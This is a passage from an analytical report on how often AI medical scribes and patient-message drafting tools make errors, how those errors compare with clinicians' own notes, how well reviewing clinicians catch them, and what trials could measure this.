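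Even the moderate arrangement could let more omissions through if clinicians assume an unflagged note is safe. For example, a GP working alone might notice half of all omissions. With a checker that flags a quarter of them, the GP might fix every flagged omission but read the unflagged notes less closely and notice only 30% of the rest. Together they would catch 47.5%, slightly fewer than the GP alone. A trial that measured only the checker's accuracy would miss this effect.

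Filing notes without review would require much better error detection. At Davis, physicians found serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated, so a hospital that wanted no more than one seriously flawed note in 200 would have to catch over 90% of the flawed drafts. The better of the two repairs caught 58.9% of critical omissions, in notes that each had only one error.

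## How often drafts are wrong, and compared with what

Whether it is enough for a checking program to find 58.9% of critical omissions depends on how many omissions the drafts contain, and on how many the doctor would have made without the software. People who would leave the checking to clinicians, share responsibility with makers and hospitals, or give part of the work to software rely on different answers to three factual questions:

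- How good are the drafts compared with notes that people write?
- Do reviewers catch the errors?
- Does responsibility fall on those who are able to prevent the harm?

The quality of the drafts determines how much a hospital needs from its reviewers. If drafts had fewer serious errors than the notes doctors write themselves, reviewers could miss a fairly high share of those errors and the records would still be better than before. If drafts had many more, reviewers would have to catch most of them just to keep the records as good as they were. Recent studies seem to disagree. In one, human notes were better than AI notes in all five test cases. In another, AI notes were better in 48 of 49 real consultations.

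### An audit of three commercial scribes

*One note in three* (Fox and colleagues, August 2026) gives a detailed count of errors in commercial products. The researchers put 142 consultations through three products, A, B and C, and collected 565 notes, because product A wrote two versions of almost every note. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they deliberately included details of a kind that scribes tend to mishandle. Products B and C worked from recordings, while A worked from a transcript and so could not make speech-recognition errors.

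A language model searched every note 12 times. In each of 11 searches it looked for one kind of error, and in the other it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded more than half as unimportant. Two models from different developers then compared each of the remaining 5,898 with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Several searches could find the same error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

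The rate was 21.3% for product A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because A worked from transcripts. The rate also varied with the consultations, from 18.3% for the scenarios with traps to 43.4% for the British recordings. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall rate, but a different mix of consultations would have changed it.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for suspected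 heart attacks, so a doctor relying on the note might withhold it from a patient who needs it.

Invented names and sexes were the second largest group. One product called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, when the real name was inaudible. In these cases, the products filled in a specific detail when they could have marked it as unknown. None of them had access to a patient record, which in many hospitals would supply the name and sex, so the researchers recalculated the rate without invented identities and invented dates. It fell to 24.8%. The rate for a scribe connected to a record system could differ, because the scribe might make other mistakes when the record and the conversation disagree.

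Products B and C both recorded physical examinations for consultations where the transcript shows none took place, such as telephone calls. In one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, but the note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. The researchers found this error in ten consultations, but they did not know how many of the others had taken place remotely, so they could not calculate a rate.

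In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately corrected this to a wrist brace. Two products recorded the spica as applied. A single consultation can't show how often scribes make this mistake, but it is hard for automated checks to catch because the words "thumb spica" are in the transcript. All three products also made a more common type of error, recording a plan as a completed action. One note recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the patient still had to book it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

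Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, without telling the clinicians which they were, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. The samples are too small to tell which, but they give no sign that the 31.3% figure is an overestimate by a practising clinician's standards.

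### How the instructions changed the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the strictness of the review. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, back to the harsher of their two reviewing models. The evidence was the same, but they now instructed the model to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

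| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsher model | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Depending on the review, the same drafts could therefore have been reported as containing errors in one note in two or in nearly every note. The lenient review kept every error that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more. For example, the panel upheld only 4.3% of the candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. If the software puts a penicillin allergy under "Social history", a GP would want to move it, but a reviewer looking for grounds to reject the error can argue that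 the note does record the allergy.

The error rate depends on what the reader needs the note for, so neither figure is the true one. In the residual-error formula, *p* has no definite value until somebody defines a serious error. A hospital that sets its limit for life-threatening mistakes but measures drafts by the lenient standard would reject every product. One that measures drafts by the strict standard may let through errors its own doctors would want to correct.

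Clinical inference causes similar disagreement. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at a company that makes documentation software, argues that many evaluations wrongly count anything not explicitly supported by the transcript as a hallucination. A good note translates everyday language into medical terms and may infer a diagnosis from incomplete information. When the researchers reclassified reasonable inferences as supported, the share of notes they flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%, as *One note in three* reports.

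They have a point. If the patient with the cough says she gets out of breath on the stairs, "exertional breathlessness" is a fair summary even though nobody used the phrase. But a generous rule about inference could also excuse a draft that says "ramipril-induced cough" when the GP had only raised the possibility. A company that sells the software also benefits from a rule under which most of its apparent errors don't count.

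### What physicians found at Davis

At the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues asked physicians who used an AI scribe to rate its drafts. The 31 volunteers, most of them in family practice or internal medicine, used the tool when they chose to in July and August 2024, and each produced between 10 and 809 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer, and together they rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts.

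The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real statements that the software had included by accident or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They reported possible bias against a group of patients in 1.1%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found at least one error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

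They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, so they found some fault with the other 32%. This is close to the 31.3% in the audit of three commercial scribes, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the errors at Davis were mild or moderate, whereas the audit excluded minor errors and graded about three quarters of its findings as critical, so serious errors look much more common in the audit. The Davis tool may have been better or the consultations easier, but the method of review could also explain much of the difference.

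The Davis physicians rated drafts of their own consultations, usually within hours of the visit, but the study did not have them compare the drafts with a recording. If a physician had forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight, a draft that left it out would have looked complete. The physicians were also volunteers and early adopters, who may have been more forgiving than their colleagues. For both reasons, they probably undercounted errors, especially omissions.

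The tool's maker supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, and the share was between 2.5% and 21.9% for the middle half of the notes. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If those notes had the same error rates as the rated drafts, about eight contained a serious error and about 46 contained something a physician would have criticised. The real numbers would be lower if physicians left those drafts alone because they were good.

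### Comparisons with notes written by people

The Davis pilot had no human notes to compare with the drafts. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, made that comparison in a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They recorded five simulated primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, write notes from the recordings. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 30 raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

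The raters used a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a questionnaire that scores a note on qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest in a case of acute low back pain, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). In that case the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to the trade publication Federal Practitioner. The AI notes were especially far behind when the recording had background noise or a speaker wore a mask.

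Five cases are too few to represent primary care, and the averages cover 11 products that may have differed widely. The researchers' contracts with the makers prevented them from publishing results for each product. But the human notes scored higher on all ten qualities in the questionnaire, so a single odd criterion does not explain the result.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found a much smaller gap between AI and physician notes. Suki, a maker of AI scribes, ran this study on its own product, using 97 recordings of real visits in five specialties. For each visit, a physician who had not been there wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Two reviewers compared it with the AI note without knowing which was which. The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

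The average quality scores were almost equal, at 4.20 out of 5 for the AI notes and 4.25 for the physicians'. Reviewers considered the AI notes more thorough but more long-winded, and preferred them overall by 47% to 39%. Reviewers can therefore prefer a note that is more likely to contain something false, so hospitals have reason not to treat satisfaction surveys as evidence of accuracy.

The recordings were probably easier than average. Palm and colleagues excluded those with very poor sound or any detail that could identify the patient, and only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified. That removed many of the situations in which the audit had found invented names. The study also used only one physician author in each specialty. Both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology strongly preferred the physician's notes, while both in general medicine preferred the software's, which may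 reflect those two authors as much as the specialties.

In three other studies, clinicians wrote their notes in the course of a consultation or their ordinary work, and the software did better.

In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) had two Australian GPs conduct four simulated consultations and type their own notes, while four AI scribes produced notes of the same consultations. The GPs' notes averaged 38 out of 50 and each scribe's notes averaged between 40 and 45, although with only four cases the overall difference could have been chance. The raters also disagreed widely, with one giving the GPs' notes an average of 27 and another giving them 46.

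In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an outpatient clinic, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes had their largest advantage in organisation and thoroughness, but the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5).

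The largest advantage for software came from a study at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compared unedited AI notes with the handwritten notes staff made at the time. The AI notes were better in 48 of 49 encounters and tied in the other, averaging 4.9 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the handwritten notes. Assessors checked both kinds of note against the same list of errors and estimated that clinically significant errors were at least five times as common in the handwritten ones. The gap might be smaller at a hospital where doctors type into structured electronic records.

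In the Veterans and Suki studies, people wrote from a recording, with no patient in front of them, and their notes scored higher overall than the software's. In the other three, clinicians had to look after a patient as well as write, and the software did as well or better. The likely explanation is that a careful person with a recording still writes a more accurate note than an AI scribe, but a busy clinician often does not write a better one. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different products and scoring methods. The older Babylon study is an exception, because its doctors' notes beat the software's, but that software dates from 2022 or earlier.

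The notes clinicians write on an ordinary day are the more relevant baseline for a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI scribe, because the drafts would replace those notes. A hospital that already employs human scribes should compare the software with their work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Morey and colleagues that made this comparison in 710 emergency department visits. Note quality was similar for adults but lower with the AI scribe for children. Physicians using the software also wrote more of the note themselves and spent longer in the notes section of the record. When software replaces a human scribe, quality may therefore stay about the same partly because the doctor does more of the work.

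### Errors in clinicians' own notes

Clinicians' notes are an unreliable standard for judging software. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes against their transcripts and found material differences in all of them. In the 53 British notes, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies, and the rest included outright errors and possibilities recorded as firm diagnoses. One clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded the bruise as certain. The models graded 345 of the 1,030 discrepancies in the British notes as critical, an average of about 6.5 per note.

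The 100% of clinicians' notes with a material discrepancy cannot be compared directly with the 31.3% of AI notes with a confirmed failure, even though both studies used many of the same recorded consultations. The AI figure counts only errors that survived a panel told to reject whatever it could, and the researchers did not put the clinicians' notes through that panel. Under the lenient instruction, 96.5% of the AI notes also had something wrong. The 100% figure does show that a study which treats a clinician's note as the correct answer will penalise software for including true facts that the clinician left out.

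Human notes can also contain what raters call hallucinations. Foo and colleagues' raters marked a GP's note down for recording a high body mass index when the conversation had mentioned only the patient's weight. They did the same when a GP said "let's get some blood tests done" and then listed liver function tests in the note. The GPs knew what they intended to order, so these entries may have been correct, whereas software would have been guessing if it had written the same line. A rater who has only the recording can't tell the difference, and may count a GP's valid knowledge as an error.

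*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, a 2025 study, cites an estimate that human-written notes contain on average at least one error and four omissions. This is close to what the GPs in the Babylon study found in doctors' notes and may come from the same data, so it may not be separate evidence.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These results can't be averaged into one error rate for software and another for people, because the studies use different units. In the same 2025 study, doctors checked 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That figure isn't directly comparable with Suki's 31%, which is a share of notes. If a typical note had 30 sentences and hallucinations occurred independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one.

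The mix of errors also depends on how researchers look for them. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in the earlier audits that *One note in three* reviews, but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' own count. Their models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because it is easier to argue that a missing fact was unimportant than that an invented one was true. The models also rejected some suspected omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, whereas other researchers count a fact as missing if it is not in the section where a clinician would look for it.

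The results agree most closely in the one comparison that uses the same unit. Taylor and colleagues found an omission in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues in 15.4%. This is mildly reassuring, although the Davis definition of an omission was broader.

People and software checking the same notes can also disagree on how many contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study from another maker (Bergman and colleagues) in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. In a related study, ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors were real, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The quality scores are no more dependable. When raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice using the PDQI-9, the two sets of scores barely correlated (0.07).

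NHS England tells organisations to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions before adopting a scribe, but does not specify how the supplier should measure it. A supplier that counts only major errors could honestly report a lower rate than a competitor that also counts minor ones. Until there is a common method, a trust should ask for the full review instructions along with the figure, and should compare two suppliers' figures only if both used the same method.

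### A test that would settle the comparison

A fair test would check human and AI notes from the same real consultations in the same way. Clinicians would write their notes as usual while the software produced its own drafts, which they would not see or edit. In a second, randomly chosen group of consultations, the clinicians would use the software normally, and researchers would keep both the draft and the signed note. A hospital with human scribes could add a third group.

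Reviewers would compare every note with the recording without knowing whether AI had drafted it. Keeping them unaware would be difficult, because AI notes tend to be longer and reviewers might recognise the style. They would also need video, or an observer in the room like those in Berdahl and colleagues' study, to check whether an examination that can't be heard on the recording took place.

The researchers would have to settle disputed definitions before they started, such as whether "liver function tests" counts as an error when the clinician said only "some blood tests", and whether an allergy in the wrong section counts as missing. Several clinicians should judge each suspected error, and the researchers should report how often those clinicians disagreed, along with the results under both a strict and a lenient standard. If human notes had fewer serious errors under both, the choice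 of standard would not matter to the comparison.

The main result should be the share of notes with at least one serious error, the figure a hospital needs for the residual-error formula. The study would have to be large because such errors are uncommon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 3% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,500 notes of each kind, treated as separate samples. The comparisons with human notes described above used between 4 and 710 consultations.

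Bergman and colleagues came closest to part of this design. They compared AI-written and clinician-written notes from 385 consultations in five countries and applied two standards of error detection to both. But the consultations were simulated, and all the researchers worked for the company whose product they tested.

The signed notes would be the most valuable part of the test. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University who led an earlier audit of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that current research does not examine the edited note that goes into the chart.

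## Whether reviewers catch the errors

The most direct evidence on how well clinicians check AI drafts comes from replies to patients' messages. US patients can message their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal, and more than 100 health systems use language models to help draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) put known errors into a few such drafts and counted how many the doctors corrected.

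The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a study of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 messages with AI-generated draft replies, edited the drafts and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

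Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed that error, and each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians.

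Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe.

Biro and colleagues suspected that the physicians missed errors partly because most drafts contained none, which may have made the physicians less watchful over time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most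 experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The two-thirds miss rate is a rough figure, because another set of four errors might have given quite a different result. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which may have made them less careful. But more than one draft in five had a planted error, whereas serious errors were much rarer in the drafts at Davis (5.3%), and rare errors may be easier to miss.

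### Why a note may be easier to check

A GP can check a draft note against her memory of the visit, but a physician checking a draft reply to a patient's message has to work out the right answer. In two of Biro's four drafts, the reviewer could find the error only by recognising an emergency the software had missed. Reviewing such a reply is more like judging a suggested diagnosis than checking a record of a conversation. Clinicians may therefore miss a smaller share of errors in notes of their own consultations than in draft replies.

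But the physicians in the experiment could read the patient's own words, while the GP may have only her memory of the conversation, which fades. The message experiment doesn't show how these two differences balance out.

### What transcriptionists contributed to dictated notes

The best evidence that review works is older and comes from Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated notes. Editing and review together cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, but the professional transcriptionists accounted for 88% of that reduction.

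The physicians concentrated on the mistakes that mattered, which was a sensible use of limited time. The transcriptionists had left 41 clinically significant errors and 420 others. By the time the physicians signed the notes, the number of significant errors had fallen by about half, but the number of others by only 27%.

Even so, some signed notes still contained obvious faults. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another had "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass".

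These results support having a human scribe edit AI drafts, provided the scribe can hear the recording. The transcriptionists had the recording, and checking the text was their job rather than something to fit in between patients. Their task was simpler, though, because the physician had already decided what the note should say. A scribe editing an AI draft also has to judge what the software should have included.

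Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that moving all the editing from transcriptionists to clinicians could increase errors if clinicians could not review the text properly. The usual AI scribe routine leaves all the editing to clinicians. Keeping a second person to review the notes costs money, although *For the record* cites a study in which clinicians who used an AI scribe with human scribe review did 12.1% more work by a standard American measure of physician productivity. That figure doesn't show whether their notes were more accurate.

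### How a draft influences the reviewer

A reviewer can also correct a draft and still be swayed by it. For a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question for the doctor. Six radiation oncologists wrote their own answers and later edited GPT-4's answers, without knowing whether a person or software had written them. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers worked, reported that the oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts acceptable to send without editing. They judged that, unedited, 7.1% could put the patient at risk and another 0.6% could pose a risk of death.

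The drafts rarely got the medical facts wrong, according to Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*. They were more often wrong about how urgent the situation was, as the drafts about the blood clot and the sick child were in Biro's experiment.

The edited answers were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the answers the oncologists wrote unaided. Some of this is harmless, since the oncologists often kept GPT-4's explanations for patients, perhaps because they were good. But the researchers also saw signs of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and asked whether clinicians would adopt GPT-4's reasoning. They did not show that the edited answers were less safe than the unaided ones.

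Something similar could happen with a consultation note. A GP who told a patient that her cough was "possibly due to the ramipril" may find "ramipril-induced cough" in the draft and change it to "probably due to ramipril". The GP has noticed the error, but the corrected note still makes the link sound more likely than she told the patient it was.

### What an edit rate measures

The share of notes left unedited, such as the 15% of Davis notes that Taylor and colleagues found, does not reliably show how carefully clinicians read. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) sensibly suggests treating a physician who stops editing altogether as a warning sign, but frequent editing does not mean the notes are safe.

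Suppose two GPs each sign 100 drafts, five of which contain a serious error. The first corrects four of the five errors and changes nothing else. The second rewrites the opening sentence of every note and catches one error. The first GP edits 4% of her drafts and misses 20% of the serious errors, while the second edits all of his and misses 80%.

The studies of edits at Irvine can't separate these two kinds of reviewer. Guo and colleagues examined 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 200 notes. Some suggest careful checking, such as changing a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or "due to" to "likely due to". But the researchers had no recordings, so they could not count the errors that clinicians had left in. They also chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how often clinicians sign a draft without editing it.

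The interviews give a better idea of why clinicians edit. Of the 30 people Guo and colleagues interviewed, 26 talked about making notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 about meeting billing, legal or evidential standards. Only 17 talked about correcting factual errors, misheard words or statements under the wrong name. People could give several reasons, and the counts don't show which mattered most. Still, doctors at a clinic with a high edit rate may be editing only for style.

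Reviewers can also do a lot of work and still have a low edit rate, because checking a correct sentence produces no edit. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with long-term illnesses. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but did not report saving significant time, because they still had to verify everything. Doctors who edited AI answers to patients' questions in *Editing with AI* (2025) described much of their effort as scanning long drafts for problems, and one called the drafts "a maze of information".

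### Whether careful review uses up the time saved

The best test of time saved is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial led by Paul Lukac of the University of California, Los Angeles. From November 2024 to January 2025, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used its rival Nabla, or carried on as usual. Compared with the usual-care group, physicians with Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5%. Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In surveys, physicians in both AI groups said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies.

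These times include whatever checking the physicians did, which may not have been enough to catch most errors. If a note takes six minutes to write by hand, a saving of 9.5% is 34 seconds, so a physician who spent one more minute checking each note would be slower than before. The physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, and if the whole saving came from those visits, it would be just under two minutes for each AI-drafted note. That might be enough time to reread a short note carefully, but not to compare it with a 1,500-word transcript, which takes about six minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

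Other studies also suggest a modest or uncertain saving. Ekstrom cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality. *For the record* found several studies in which clinicians spent less time on notes even though the notes got longer, which gave them more text to check.

Both groups with AI scribes in Lukac's trial also reported improvements on a measure of burnout and working conditions, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Physicians who are less worn out by typing may have more attention left for checking the notes, or they may be so relieved that they check less. The trial's results don't show which happens.

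Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2026) warned in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that editing drafted replies to messages might take longer than writing them. They had expert clinicians answer 300 real messages without the usual time pressure, then compared each answer with drafts by three small language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Drafts from the unadapted models contained on average 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' answers.

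Taken literally, those numbers mean a clinician would delete nearly the whole draft. But the method counts everything the clinician would not have written as a deletion, whereas the oncologists in the Lancet study were happy to keep much of what GPT-4 had added. It also weights adding and deleting a sentence equally, though deleting is usually quicker. Larger models and drafts adapted to the clinicians' habits may also do better.

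The Dartmouth study did not time any editing, which *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* leaves to future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it.

Checking is slower still for someone who was not at the consultation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed patients by text and drafted a note and a message to the patient, which primary care physicians then reviewed. The review took around 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This suggests that a reviewer who has to reconstruct a case from the file may need more than half the time it would take to see the patient, although checking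 an ordinary note should be quicker because these physicians were also reviewing proposed diagnoses.

A hospital therefore probably cannot have both thorough review and the full time saving. A clinician who checks the draft from memory right after the visit may keep some of the time saved, but checking it against the transcript almost certainly uses up all of it.

### Whether omissions are harder to spot

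People usually argue that omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to remember what is missing. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that plausible-sounding text in a draft can also hide an omission.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* suggests that human reviewers miss omissions because they miss errors in general. Automated checkers find added content far more easily than omissions, but the physicians in Biro's experiment caught both kinds of error at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each.

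That comparison depends on only four drafts. Their omissions also differ from those in a clinical note. The draft about the sick child failed to mention an emergency, but the physician could see the child's symptoms in the parent's message. When a draft note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the GP may have nothing on the screen to remind her of it.

In the dictation study, the number of missing words or phrases fell by 24% between the transcriptionists' edit and the physicians' signature, while the number of added ones fell by 18% and the number of wrong words by 42%. The physicians were therefore no worse at restoring missing words than at removing added ones, though they did better with wrong words, which often make a sentence read oddly. Most of these errors involved everyday English rather than medical facts, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well physicians would catch a missing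 allergy.

Evidence from live use weakly suggests the opposite, that reviewers do catch errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,570 messages at Stanford. Clinicians had used the AI draft in 132 cases and discarded it in the rest. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded, so they were rejecting many of the bad drafts. But a few subtle faults were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failures to tell the patient to seek more urgent care.

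The largest of those differences was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132. A language model labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's for only half of a sample of 100 messages. The overall gap between used and discarded drafts is large enough to take seriously, but the pattern for omissions could be noise.

Clinicians do catch some omissions in notes. One clinician interviewed at Irvine said that edits to the history usually added "pertinent negatives", such as a symptom the patient had denied. Doctors ask about many of these in a set order, so a gap may stand out. The patient's passing remark about loose skirts is not on any such list, and a GP could easily forget it. Omissions may well be harder to spot in notes, particularly when the missing fact was a surprise, but nobody has measured this properly. A hospital that worries only about omissions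 is relying on its reviewers to delete false statements, but the physicians in Biro's experiment also let most of the objective errors through.

### Aids to review

Several changes to the software or the working day might help reviewers catch errors. Trials of these changes with AI-drafted notes are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Some products could link each sentence of a draft to the part of the transcript it came from, so a GP who doubted a dose could check it in seconds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to expect links to help. To help the GP find omissions, the software would have to show which parts of the conversation it had not used, and most of those would be small talk.

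Reviewers may also fail to check the source even when they have it. The physicians in Biro's experiment had the patient's message and still missed most of the errors. Links might make a false sentence look better supported than it is. According to the same review, explaining software's recommendations does not consistently reduce people's bias towards it, and sometimes makes them trust wrong recommendations more.

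A tool could also highlight doubtful passages. The transcriptionists did a simple version of this by leaving blanks, which were conspicuous, yet 16 notes went into the record with the blanks still there. This doesn't show that marks are useless, because the count excludes the blanks that physicians filled in. An automated checker's marks would be less reliable than a transcriptionist's blanks, and clinicians who saw many false alarms might learn to ignore them.

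Guo and colleagues recommend training clinicians in a fixed routine instead of just telling them to review the draft. The routine would begin with the details that carry the most risk, such as drug names and doses, tests, patients' identities and how certain a diagnosis is. This takes little effort, but it directs attention to what is already in the draft. Adding a few questions for every visit, such as whether the patient mentioned an allergy, would help with omissions. Some clinicians at Irvine already summarise the visit aloud before the patient leaves, which lets the software record the plan if it missed it earlier and may refresh the clinician's memory.

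The most obvious remedy is to set aside time for review. The commentary in Medical Economics raises the question of whether schedules leave time to check notes or are built on the assumption that the software got them right. If a practice reserved two minutes after each appointment, a GP who sees 25 patients a day would need 50 minutes, the equivalent of five ten-minute appointments. Before giving up those appointments, a practice manager would want to know how many errors the reviews would catch, but there is no good estimate.

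A hospital could also plant errors in live use by having the software occasionally insert a false statement into a draft or leave out a true one, then reveal the change when the clinician tries to sign. This would directly measure how often clinicians miss errors, and those who expected a planted error might read more carefully. A fault in the system could put a deliberate falsehood into a patient's record, so the software would have to keep the original draft and block the altered one from being filed, copied or sent.

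### The missing experiment

NYU Langone, a New York health system, plans a trial in which some clinicians will have an AI drafting tool and others will not, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. It will compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time they spend on them. This could show whether the tool improves the final notes, but not what share of the errors clinicians caught, unless the researchers also knew which errors the drafts had contained.

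The research lacks a planted-error study of notes from visits that the reviewer attended. Researchers would insert hallucinations, misattributions and omissions of similar seriousness into a small share of drafts. To avoid risk to patients, they could begin with actors in a simulated clinic. Clinicians would see a full list of patients at a normal pace, signing some notes immediately and others at the end of the day. The study would measure how often they miss each kind of error and how quickly memory stops helping them.

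The next stage would run in working clinics, with the safeguards described above. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to review drafts as usual, with links to the transcript, or with two minutes set aside for the review. In a fourth group, a human scribe would use the recording to edit the draft before the clinician reviewed it. The researchers would record how many planted errors reviewers caught, how often they removed something true, and how long each review took.

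Such a trial would not have to be very large. Researchers would need about 130 flawed drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 67% to 50%. If one draft in 20 contained a planted error, each group would need 2,600 drafts, and rather more in practice because some clinicians are consistently better reviewers than others. The Davis pilot alone produced 7,545 drafts in two months. The clinicians would have to know in advance that some drafts contained planted errors. They would probably read more carefully as a result, so the miss rate in ordinary clinics would be at least as high as in the trial.

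## Dividing supervision and liability among clinician, hospital and maker

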